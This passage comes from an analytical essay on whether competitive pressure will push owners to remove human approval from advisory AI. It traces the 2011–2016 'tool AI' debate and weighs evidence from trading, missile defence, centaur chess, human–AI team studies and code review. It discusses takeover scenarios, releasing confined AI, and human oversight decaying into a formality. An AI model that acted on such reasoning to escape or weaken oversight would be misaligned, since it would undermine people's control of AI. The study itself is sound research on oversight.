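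For this to work, the first owner's lead must be longer than the delay that human approval causes. Suppose that having people read the plans and carry them out takes ten hours longer than letting the AI act. An owner who switched on their AI a day before a rival with an agent would still finish fourteen hours ahead. If the delay were thirty hours, the rival would finish six hours ahead. Karnofsky assumed a longer lead on 15 June, when he wrote that the owner of a new GMAGI might feel confident of "at least a week head start" and would regard that as plenty. A decisive lead therefore does not always make the value of autonomy irrelevant, and how long such a lead would last is a separate question.

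Karnofsky also described what he would do as a greedy and unethical owner. He would try to take over the world immediately. If he needed a better AI first, he would have the program repeatedly modify its prediction function and calculate a plan for taking over, until the plan was fast and certain enough, and then display it to him. He would be very unwilling to let the AI act on its own, especially if he knew the institute's arguments about how dangerous that was, and he would not trust research on Friendliness enough to change his mind.

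Even the villain in Karnofsky's example keeps a tool, but he controls only the last step, because nobody approves the modifications while the loop is running. The example therefore includes much of what Tallinn had predicted. Under time pressure, the owner stops checking how the system changes and decides only what it does in the world. Whether that is enough depends on whether he can still judge the plan it displays.

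The first-owner reply also assumes that the first owner is willing to use the lead against everyone else. A careful first owner might decline to take over the world. Reckless people could then switch on their own systems, and the pressure that Tallinn described would return. Karnofsky's claim that the first reckless person would probably win seems to require that no careful person had already used an earlier lead to prevent it. The reply protects confinement only if the first owner is both cautious with the AI and ruthless with competitors, or if some authority deals with the competitors instead. Either way, it offers little reassurance about the outcome. Karnofsky himself had called the system "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

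Tallinn came closest to an answer on 13 June. Still treating the GMAGI as a narrow AI, he asked whether the team using it could become powerful enough to delay or block a true AGI, perhaps by setting up an all-controlling world government. He thought the chance was real but significantly below 50 per cent, because a narrow AI would leave its owners open to attack in the fields it did not cover. Karnofsky's system was not necessarily narrow, so the estimate does not apply directly to its owner.

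On 22 June, Karnofsky came closer to disputing premise 1. He wrote that almost all software to date made predictions and suggestions for people to use, and that people connected it to something that acts only when they were very confident that this was safe. He expected AGI to follow the same pattern because software of this kind was "most useful to and safe for humans". His description of existing software fits a word processor or a route planner, but it fits automated trading much less well, since by 2011 trading programs were already placing orders faster than any person could approve them.

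In the same email, Karnofsky summarised their disagreement over whether people would use a GMAGI to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn expected them to set their system to improve itself, to make sure they had the best one first. Karnofsky thought they wouldn't if it was unsafe, and that a system able to improve itself would probably be useful enough already. He put the difference down to intuition. Two days later, Tallinn described Karnofsky as at least 99 per cent confident that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three being true at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position, but perhaps close enough for now. Neither man returned to the time an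 AI spends waiting for a person, and they agreed to publish the emails.

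## The tool AI dispute and later statements, 2012 to 2016

When Karnofsky published his criticism of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, nobody there had written a proper answer to the idea of tool AI. After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said he thought the complaint about tools was mistaken but admitted that the institute had not yet addressed it "in clear argumentative writing". Replies based on competition existed only in conversations, emails and old comments, and Karnofsky's readers now added more. An academic survey took up the competition argument in 2013.

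### Karnofsky on the "race for power"

Karnofsky listed three replies that he kept hearing. Some people thought AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process was bound to produce an agent. Others thought a tool would have to act in order to collect data. The third reply, which he called "Race for power", was that people would choose to build agents to gain power quickly and get ahead of other teams.

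Karnofsky did not dispute that people might do this, but he argued that it was no reason to support the institute. He wrote that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world without being very sure that it will help and not harm. A programmer who releases an agent to win a race is ignoring that wisdom out of short-sighted greed. Such a person would not use a theory of Friendliness, because building it in would almost certainly slow the project down greatly. Karnofsky concluded that the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which in effect meant trying to make premise 4 false.

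His reply turns the competition argument against the people who used it most. If rivals ruin an owner who waits for human approval, they may also ruin one who spends years getting an AI's goals right. The two delays differ, since the first haulage firm's manager holds up every booking for as long as the firm uses its AI, while a builder works out the AI's goals once. Somebody could do that work in advance and give it away. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* made roughly this point, writing that if the institute already had code that could be added to an AI to make it friendly, even a greedy programmer would use it. This is persuasive only if strangers could add Friendliness without help, and Yudkowsky's insistence on specialists suggests that they couldn't. The commenter also doubted that it would take greed to produce an unfriendly AI, because a programmer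 might sincerely believe in a theory of friendliness that doesn't work.

Karnofsky had a separate reason to distrust agents. He imagined the institute building an AI that it believed to be Friendly, after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent because complex plans usually fail without feedback, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this view. Anyone who accepts both his estimate and the competition argument should expect a catastrophe whichever team wins, and should therefore value stopping the race far more than winning it.

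Karnofsky expected a tool-AGI to help people think through the problem of Friendliness and to let them safely test any goals they later wanted to give an agent. His plan therefore requires an adviser to remain competitive only until its owner knows how to build a safe agent. The plan fails if rivals with agents pull ahead before then, so it depends heavily on how long the testing takes.

### "Slow and impotent"

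The bluntest reply based on competition came from a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, who called Karnofsky's tools "intrinsically slow and impotent" because they can act only by displaying things to people and they keep humans in the loop. The commenter argued that the future would not belong to the builders of such machines, so people had a strong motive to cut the humans out and give the machines more powerful ways to act. The commenter added that industrial automation was already doing this on a large scale.

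Tyler had complained about slowness in 2008. The AI's inability to act is a different problem, and an owner can fix it while keeping a person in the loop. The first haulage firm could connect its AI to the booking system and still require the manager to press a button before each booking. The firm would save the time its staff spend on the telephone, but it would still need somebody awake at night to approve bookings.

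One reader who wanted people to take tool AI seriously conceded that having humans carry out every step, down to reading the next piece of input, sounded "hopelessly slow". The reader still thought the idea deserved investigation, because designers would get far more feedback from a tool, while an agent might give them only one chance. An owner in a race has a reason to choose speed over feedback, although everyone else has a reason to want the opposite.

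Another commenter in the same thread agreed about slowness and gave the example of an advisory stock trader, which would lose to the fully automated traders that already acted within milliseconds. Somebody asked whether human traders didn't still exist, and argued that if they could still make money, those with a smart adviser would make more. The respondent agreed that people with tools still dominated trading that was six to twelve orders of magnitude slower than high-frequency trading, but said that only algorithms could compete in high-frequency trading itself. If the fastest trades take a microsecond, those slower trades take between one second and about eleven and a half days. The respondent also said that high-frequency trading made up more than half of share trading volume, and guessed that the part of the market dominated by people with tools was shrinking.

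The first commenter had written as if agents would win everywhere. The discussion of traders improved the argument by tying the result to how quickly an opportunity disappears. An adviser is useless if the opportunity is gone before a person can read the advice, but it loses little if the decision can wait until next week. However, the figure for trading volume does not show how much business remains for people, because a program that buys and sells the same share a thousand times in a day adds far more to the volume than an investor who buys it once and keeps it for ten years.

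Other commenters pointed to machines that people already allowed to act on their own. One listed automatic cars, autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers, and predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." The pacemaker shows how valuable autonomy can be, since a device that only told a doctor when the patient's heart should beat would be worthless. But the patient has no rivals, and the device does one thing that engineers have tested thoroughly. Another commenter mentioned scripts that check servers and send an email when something is wrong, and a robot that cleaned the living room. This commenter argued that when people have the technology for a tool-AGI, they will also have the technology for an agent, and will want agents at least as much as they do now.

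A systems administrator who joined the discussion described converting tools into agents as an ordinary part of the job. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Eventually it might run as a daemon, a program that works unattended in the background. The administrator made this change because there was always more work to do, not because a competitor forced it. The administrator also said that learning to build daemons that didn't make a mess had taken long experience and many errors, and that they still produced surprises. This account supports premise 2 for small programs whose mistakes an expert can clean up. It also fits Karnofsky's expectation that people let software act once they have learned to trust it.

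Several readers thought somebody would build an agent no matter what careful people did. One of them compared Karnofsky's proposal to hoping, before the atomic bomb, that scientists would agree to work on something less destructive. Someone replied that nobody seems to have built cobalt bombs or bombs that could crack a planet. A commenter answered that such bombs need enormous infrastructure and political will, while an agent would require only knowledge once computers were powerful enough. The reader who had made the atomic bomb comparison added that destroying the planet would benefit nobody, whereas AI seemed to promise something "priceless". If that is right, premise 1 affects premise 4, because a ban is harder to maintain when breaking it brings a large benefit.

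Someone else imagined that in 2080 a student could buy enough computing power for $200 to make an agent in a week, and asked who would be comfortable relying on a gentleman's agreement. The worry is that so many people could build an agent, and it would remain even if agents were a poor investment.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published in June 2012, Yudkowsky argued that a planning oracle would take much the same skills to build as an agent and would be hard to specify safely. He also argued that the institute had not been negligent in leaving the idea undiscussed, and that the world needed full-time specialists in Friendly AI. Most of the reply is not about competition between advisory AI and AI that acts.

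His case on specification began from a sketch of a program that Karnofsky had given Tallinn in 2011. The program scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky counted four parts whose workings nobody had explained:

- understanding what the user wants
- predicting the consequences of an action
- finding a good plan without examining every possible one
- explaining the plan to the user

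Finding a plan is hard even in small problems. Yudkowsky noted that it took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that did better than people at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. It would never find the perfect answer to a general question, only a good one, and which one it found would depend partly on the user's request and partly on what its search methods made easy to find.

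Explanation is no easier. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the chess computer Deep Blue tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game. The player asks why, and the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. An owner without rivals would face the same problem, but it still affects the competition argument. If the first haulage firm's manager can't follow the reasons for a plan, his approval delays the lorries and catches few mistakes.

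Yudkowsky wrote that whoever decides to build a planning oracle should understand on a technical level what people gain by routing its plans through a human. He had thought about this a good deal but hadn't made much progress on stating the benefit precisely. Without an answer, it is hard to say how much an owner loses by removing the human.

Yudkowsky raised the economic point only in the part of his reply about negligence. Karnofsky had complained that the institute had published practically nothing on tools. Yudkowsky answered that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the mathematician I. J. Good, or Vinge, among others. Karnofsky had also told Tallinn that software naturally develops as something that makes suggestions to people, and Yudkowsky offered counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory, and cars change the fuel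 mix and apply stability control, without asking the user first. Factory robots "don't operate as human-worn bracelets whose blinking lights suggest motion", and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

He thought people overlook such programs because they notice only the software that communicates with them. In most cases, human advice was too expensive or added too little to justify involving a person. People remained involved mainly where AIs still lacked some ability. In some work on proving theorems, for example, a person acts as the oracle by suggesting a route to the proof, which the program then follows.

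These examples are good evidence for premise 1, because they compare programs of equal ability. A bracelet could flash exactly the right instructions and still be a very poor way to run an assembly line. The examples also refute part of Karnofsky's 2012 claim that practically all software "can (and usually does) run as a tool". "Can" is defensible, since a programmer could make a computer display each decision about memory and wait for a click, but "usually does" is not. The examples are consistent with Karnofsky's other claim to Tallinn, that people connect software to something that acts only when they are very confident it is safe. Engineers can test a fuel system under all the conditions it will meet, but nobody could do that for an AGI.

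Yudkowsky's cost-benefit point applies to a monopolist as well as to a firm with rivals, since both save money by leaving out unnecessary approvals. He used it to show that people working on AI would not automatically think of tools first. He did not argue that the owners of tools would go out of business, and he left open whether a planning oracle might turn out to be the best solution.

Karnofsky replied in the comments to the charge of negligence, but did not discuss the engines and robots. He agreed that the institute shouldn't be expected to answer every possible criticism of its plans, but thought it reasonable to expect answers to the stronger ones. How much the omission mattered therefore depended largely on how strong one found the case for tool AI.

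### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

Kaj Sotala, who had written about two competing corporations in 2008, returned to the subject with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) surveys proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, including social measures such as regulation, outside constraints such as boxing, and designs meant to make an AI safe from within. Its discussion of oracles is probably the fullest academic statement of the competition argument from these years.

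Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant in any broad domain that combines high stakes, opponents, and a need to act quickly. If a system owner's opponents also make their systems more autonomous, an arms race begins, and the owner may have "little choice but to give increasing amounts of control" to AI. They gave high-frequency trading and robotic weapons as examples. The general intelligence required would depend on the domain, but they thought corporate management, fraud detection and warfare could use all the intelligence available.

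Their three conditions make the claim easier to test than a claim that agents always win. A haulier needs to act quickly when a lorry breaks down, but not when choosing where to build a depot. Corporate management fits the conditions less well than fraud detection or warfare, because a merger may take months to negotiate, which leaves the directors plenty of time to read advice. Their company might benefit from an extremely intelligent AI, but it could get most of that benefit from an adviser.

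High stakes increase the reward for acting before an opponent does, but they can also favour caution, because missing an error that a person would have caught does more harm. Opponents may look for ways to trick a system that nobody checks, and fraudsters certainly would. Speed is therefore the most important of the three conditions, because without it the other two could just as well be reasons for an owner to keep a person in the loop.

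The survey also reports the economist James Miller's point that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might release an AI even while believing it to be dangerous. Suppose a defeated leader has a 1 per cent chance of surviving if the AI remains confined and a 5 per cent chance if it goes free. A leader who cares mainly about surviving will release it, even though the leader will probably die anyway and the AI may kill many other people. The war case is closer to the competition argument than the case of the dying owner, because a rival has caused the desperation. The leader only has to believe that this AI might help when nothing else will, not that agents are generally better than advisers.

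Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed that safety cannot depend on confinement for long. They thought owners would face too many temptations to turn an oracle into an agent, though they still saw oracles as a possible stepping stone towards safer AIs that act freely. Karnofsky similarly hoped that a tool would help people test the goals of a later agent, but Sotala and Yampolskiy were less confident that owners would wait for the tests to finish.

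### Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on oracles

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that they seemed to assume an oracle was an agent trapped in a box. The paper's conclusion was about whether people could control an oracle, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim that an oracle's owner would lose to a competitor.

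Armstrong's posts on tools and agents, including his reply to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, gave other reasons to doubt that advisory AI would be safe or would stay advisory. None of these reasons relied on market pressure.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom devoted a chapter to oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. He agreed that oracles had an obvious attraction, because their builders would rely less on the system's motives than the builders of a sovereign would. But an oracle could give its operator enormous power, which the operator might use unwisely or selfishly, and a sovereign might offer some protection against this. He concluded that the four kinds of system were hard to rank by safety, and that the ranking might depend on the circumstances in which people used them.

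Bostrom's worry about the operator resembles Karnofsky's first-owner reply. An oracle that gives its owner a decisive lead has not lost out to an agent. In this part of the book, Bostrom worried more that an oracle would be too valuable to its owner than that it would not be valuable enough.

Bostrom came closer to an economic argument when he discussed whether ordinary software, written for one purpose at a time, could make general intelligence unnecessary. He argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of work for programmers to write a separate program for each, and that the work would change before they had finished, so software that could learn new tasks for itself and discover tasks that needed doing would have a great advantage.

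Most of that advantage comes from generality. A haulier could use a general adviser that learns about both customs law and refrigerated lorries, with a manager still approving every booking. Autonomy matters mainly for the software that discovers new tasks, because an owner who wants tasks discovered presumably wants someone or something to start on them. Bostrom therefore gave a strong reason to expect general AI but a weaker one to expect it to act without approval.

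Bostrom also warned that a tool could behave dangerously if it searched hard enough for solutions. In one experiment he described, an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator instead produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A more powerful search might produce plans that were just as unexpected and much more harmful. If agent-like behaviour was going to appear anyway, he thought it might be better to design an agent deliberately. He didn't accept that safety could rest on advisory AI, but competition was not his main reason.

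### Omohundro and Christiano on safe systems that act

Omohundro began *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) by claiming that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. He observed that most existing systems behaved as programmed, and that a person was usually in the loop when a system did something new. Involving a person limited how quickly the system could take new actions, and acting faster could be an enormous advantage in a contest or an emergency.

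Omohundro addressed a weakness in Yudkowsky's examples by focusing on new actions. Engineers let a factory robot move without approval because they have already checked its movements. The harder question is whether owners will let a machine choose actions that nobody has checked, and Omohundro thought competition would push them to.

Omohundro accepted premises 1 and 3, at least where speed matters, and wanted to make the systems themselves safe. His Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy would start with limited autonomous systems whose safety their builders could prove mathematically, then use those systems to help build more powerful ones. The limits might put these systems at a commercial disadvantage, since a competitor who skipped the proofs could offer a less restricted system sooner. Omohundro's plan therefore also included ways to stop harmful systems, which would help to make premise 4 false.

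Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who wrote blog posts on AI safety between 2014 and 2016, made competitiveness part of the problem researchers had to solve. In *The Steering Problem*, he asked how to use an AI's human-level abilities to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. A design that was safe but much less useful would not be a full answer, because people would be tempted to use something else.

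In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano argued that better coordination could make up for weaker technical solutions, and the other way round. On this view, a safe system doesn't have to match its rivals exactly. If safe AI costs its owner £1 more per delivery, a modest agreement among hauliers may be enough to protect it, but at £6 more the agreement has to withstand a much stronger temptation to cheat. Christiano thus treated premises 3 and 4 as matters of degree that affect each other, whereas most earlier writers had argued as if each was simply true or false.

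One of his proposals, *Approval-directed agents* (2014), tried to keep much of the benefit of human judgement without making the AI wait for it. The AI estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The haulage firm's manager could sleep through a breakdown while the AI booked the replacement it predicted he would have chosen. His judgement would guide the booking only as accurately as the AI could predict it, and the lorry would leave before he could object.

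Christiano accepted a large part of the competition argument. He agreed that people would be reluctant to use a safe system that was much less useful, so he designed an AI that could act. In a 2016 essay, Gwern went further and claimed that acting would make AIs more intelligent as well as more useful.

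## What human approval costs and what it adds

Premise 1 compares two AIs of equal ability, so any difference in what they earn comes from the person who approves the adviser's plans. Approval takes time and adds wages, but the person may catch errors. Early writers wrote a lot about the time and very little about the errors, although an owner considering whether to remove the person needs to know about both.

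### Delay and throughput

When Tyler and others called human approval slow, they conflated delay, which is the time between a proposal and the action, with throughput, which is the number of proposals that get through in a day. If the first haulage firm's AI produces 600 plans an hour and its manager can read 60, the firm can keep up by hiring nine more managers. But each plan will still wait a minute while a manager reads it, however many managers the firm hires.

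Some of the delay in getting human approval comes from a shortage of staff. If a lorry breaks down at three in the morning and the manager gets up at seven, it waits four hours for a decision. With a night manager, it waits only a minute or two. The haulier can therefore get most of the time savings an agent offers by paying for a night shift. Extra staff can't remove the last minute of delay, but that hardly matters for a lorry.

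Human review takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. If an AI needs a day to work out a plan, an hour's review adds about 4 per cent. If it needs a second, a one-minute review accounts for nearly all the time.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose, using made-up figures, that each decision is worth 1 to the owner and takes the AI 1 second. A person's review takes 60 seconds and costs 0.05. An error costs 100. The AI gets 0.5 per cent of decisions wrong when it acts alone, and 0.01 per cent of decisions are still wrong after a person has approved them.

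| | AI acts | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a decision | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of errors | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Cost of review | 0 | 0.05 |
| Earned per decision | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Time per decision | 1 second | 61 seconds |
| Earned per second | 0.50 | about 0.015 |

If there is always another decision waiting and the owner has one reviewer, an AI that acts earns more than thirty times as much as one that advises, but if the number of decisions is fixed, the advisory AI earns more. A haulier with 200 deliveries a day would earn 188 with human approval and 100 without it, and one manager could review all 200 in under three and a half hours.

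The result also depends on the cost of an error, C. With a fixed number of decisions, the two arrangements earn the same when 1 − 0.005C = 0.95 − 0.0001C, or when C is about 10. With unlimited decisions and one reviewer, the right-hand side is divided by 61, and the break-even C rises to about 197. An AI acting alone would earn nothing at C = 200, so a fast agent earns more than a slow adviser until errors cancel almost all of the agent's profit.

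The owner with unlimited decisions could also hire more reviewers. If the AI keeps working while earlier proposals wait, each reviewer brings in 0.94 a minute. With thirty-two reviewers the adviser would earn as much as the agent, and with sixty it would earn 0.94 a second. At these prices the owner should hire people, and would have reason to remove them only if a review cost more than 0.49. But hiring does not help an owner whose opportunities disappear after ten seconds.

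The figures so far assume that the owner bears the full loss from every error. If customers or strangers bear nine-tenths of it, both break-even costs rise tenfold, to about 1,970 and 102. An error that costs 100 in total then costs the owner 10. Even with a fixed number of decisions, acting earns the owner 0.95 and approval 0.949, so the owner has a very slight reason to dismiss the reviewer. If we count everyone's losses, approval is still worth 0.94 and acting 0.50.

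The example makes generous assumptions about the reviewer, who catches 49 out of 50 errors and never blocks a good decision. Catching one error in ten would be enough to justify the review. But a reviewer who caught half the errors and rejected more than about a fifth of the good decisions would leave the owner worse off than having no reviewer. A reviewer who approved everything unread would reduce the owner's result by 0.05.

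### Trading and missile defence

High-frequency trading was the early writers' favourite example. Premise 1 was true there and still is, because no number of reviewers could approve an order fast enough. Trading firms let programs place orders without approval, and regulators have concentrated on limits that work at the machine's speed. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. People choose the strategies and limits, watch the results and can stop the program, which puts them on the loop.

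Software that acts without human approval can put its owner at serious risk. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Outside investors had to rescue Knight, and it merged with a rival the following year. A better automatic limit might have prevented the loss, but having a person approve each order was not a practical option, because a firm that worked that way could not have done business in the fastest markets.

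Sotala and Yampolskiy's other main example was robotic weapons, and missile defence is the clearest case. A warship's crew may have only seconds to respond. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. If many missiles arrive together, the crew also has to make many decisions at once, and it can't add people in the middle of an attack.

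American policy reflects both problems. A Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force and requires senior officials to conduct an additional review of many autonomous weapons. It exempts from that review certain systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or overwhelmingly numerous attacks while a person supervises and can intervene.

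Whether human approval is worth the delay depends on the setting, as the American air-defence system Patriot shows. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A task force of the US Defense Science Board later found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, so waiting would usually have done little harm, while a mistake could kill an ally. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

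Trading and missile defence favour premise 1 because a machine on the other side determines how quickly decisions must be made. The choice of actions is also narrow. A trading program can buy, sell or cancel, and its owner can express most of the limits as numbers. The firm can also tell within moments whether many trades made money, so it can test a program on an enormous number of past cases.

Some ordinary business decisions also leave little room for human approval. A bank has to check a card payment for fraud while the customer waits at the till, and most of Yudkowsky's examples, such as fuel control in cars, involve decisions that come too fast or matter too little for a person to consider each one. A haulier choosing a site for a depot, by contrast, is in no hurry, rarely makes such a choice, and won't know for a long time whether it was right. The early cases show that autonomy can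 be enormously valuable, but they provide little evidence of how much of the economy works that way.

### Human–computer chess teams

Chess players have spent decades finding out what a person can add to a computer. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced advanced chess, in which a player consults a computer during the game. Freestyle tournaments later admitted teams with several people and several chess programs, known as engines. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, the plan was for the engine to calculate and check tactics while the person supplied strategic judgement and long-term plans. In Kasparov's account, skill at directing several engines could make up for weaker chess.

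Correspondence chess should be where a person is most likely to still help an engine. Players may use engines and have days to consider a move, so taking time to think is not a disadvantage. Leonardo Ljubicic, the new world champion, told The Washington Times (2016) that no significant result was possible without engines and databases.

People could still find moves that the engines missed. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game in which the engines of the time favoured castling because it left White a pawn ahead, although the resulting endgame was a certain draw. Edwards won by moving a rook instead, a move whose benefit lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In a 2017 game, he surprised the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move he had found himself and confirmed by computer.

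Edwards later won the 32nd world championship, but by then he thought the human contribution had almost disappeared. He finished with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events were regularly ending without a win. He thought the main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in fixed positions, which he tried in the final against Sergey Osipov. After 37 moves he had forced Osipov to advance a pawn one step. Forcing the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

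Results collected by CCLA, the American correspondence chess league, show the same trend. Draws made up 75 per cent of games in the 25th world championship final and 93.4 per cent in the 30th. The share fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd, but one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four other games had a winner. The person may still have contributed to a drawn game, since two teams that never made a mistake would probably draw as well. But an owner has little reason to pay for help that almost never changes a result.

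People then looked for a different role in the team. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* presents tournament evidence suggesting that traditional chess skill predicts results less well once strong engines are involved, while skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines matters more. Programs have started to do some of this work too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) notes that the person in a freestyle team had often decided which engine to follow when the engines disagreed. A system that combined up to ten AIs was now making such choices itself, and it played better than AlphaZero, one of the strongest chess programs, did alone.

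*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this role more directly. In 1,000 games, a manager program chose which member of a team of engines would make each move. When the manager was a strong chess engine, the team scored at most 0.501 on a scale that counts wins and draws. The team scored 0.5435 with a manager that had no explicit training in chess and couldn't see the recommended moves, but had learned which engines to rely on. Both managers were programs, so the result doesn't measure human managers, but it shows that chess knowledge may be the wrong qualification for the job.

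Once a machine is far better than a person at a particular decision, a person who intervenes is much more likely to spoil its choice than to improve it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". The review accepts that people may still be valuable in setting objectives or handling exceptions. Chess hardly tests those abilities, because everyone agrees on the goal and the board shows all the relevant information. A haulage manager may know things that are missing from the AI's data, such as that a customer is about to go bankrupt, or that the cheapest route passes a school where a driver recently had an accident.

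### Experiments on human–AI teams

Researchers have run similar comparisons outside chess. Let P(H) be a person's performance alone, P(A) the AI's performance alone, and P(H+A) their performance together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* defines two ways in which a team can succeed:

- augmentation, P(H+A) − P(H), is the team's advantage over the person
- synergy, P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, is its advantage over whichever of the two does better alone

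An owner deciding whether to remove the person needs to know P(H+A) − P(A), the performance of the person and the AI together minus that of the AI alone. This equals synergy whenever the AI alone outperforms the person alone. These experiments are useful for testing premise 1 because they compare the same AI with and without a person, so the AI's ability is the same in both cases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well the person and the AI each performed alone and how well they performed together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the first haulage firm's manager does. The analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in performance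 in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring systems can be averaged together. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both partners when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

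In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people were right 55 per cent of the time. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, so the AI did better alone. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human approval is most valuable while the AI is worse than people at the task, and loses its value as the AI improves.

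The type of task also mattered. Teams lost performance (−0.27) when they had to choose among set options. They gained performance (0.19) when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, but this result was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with much routine filling in. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, which could also have been due to chance.

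The evidence is mixed on whether better AI fixes the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A follow-up published in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), gives less reason for optimism. AI agents searched for experiments involving generative AI, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, at 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, at −0.35. Hardly any of these studies had been in the earlier analysis.

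The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The automated process could also have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Unlike in 2024, teams in which people and AI divided the work did better than other teams. This association may have other causes, but it suggests that an owner could gain by giving people part of the job instead of asking them to approve everything.

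People can trust an AI too little as well as too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of radiologists whose average performance did not improve when they received an AI's predictions, because they gave those predictions too little weight. A manager who overrules good plans costs the firm money, as does one who approves bad plans.

The two analyses support premise 1 for tasks that the AI already does better than the person, even if approval takes no time. They don't settle it for owners who mainly fear rare disasters. The earlier experiments judged accuracy on between 15 and 500 images. At the error rate in the illustration, 15 decisions would usually contain no errors, and 500 would contain two or three. Experiments of that size can't show whether a person would catch the one mistake that ruins the firm, and a small loss of average accuracy might be worth accepting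 to catch it.

### When approval becomes a formality

The illustration assumed that the reviewer reads every proposal. Sotala's account of an AI that stays in its box but ends up making the decisions drew on a 1992 article by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn. They discussed APACHE, a medical system that uses measurements such as blood pressure to estimate how likely an intensive-care patient is to die. Doctors might consult it when deciding whether to continue treatment. The doctor would still sign the decision, but Friedman and Kahn worried that as the system became established, staff would come to follow it more or less automatically, and even an experienced doctor would find it hard to challenge.

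Their example was a warning about what might happen. Software companies, where AI writes code and people are supposed to check it, now provide much better evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which traditionally waits for a colleague's approval.

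The company approached its target after ten months. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

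Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that people had stopped checking. But reviewers with twice the load were probably giving each change less attention. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, because reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume.

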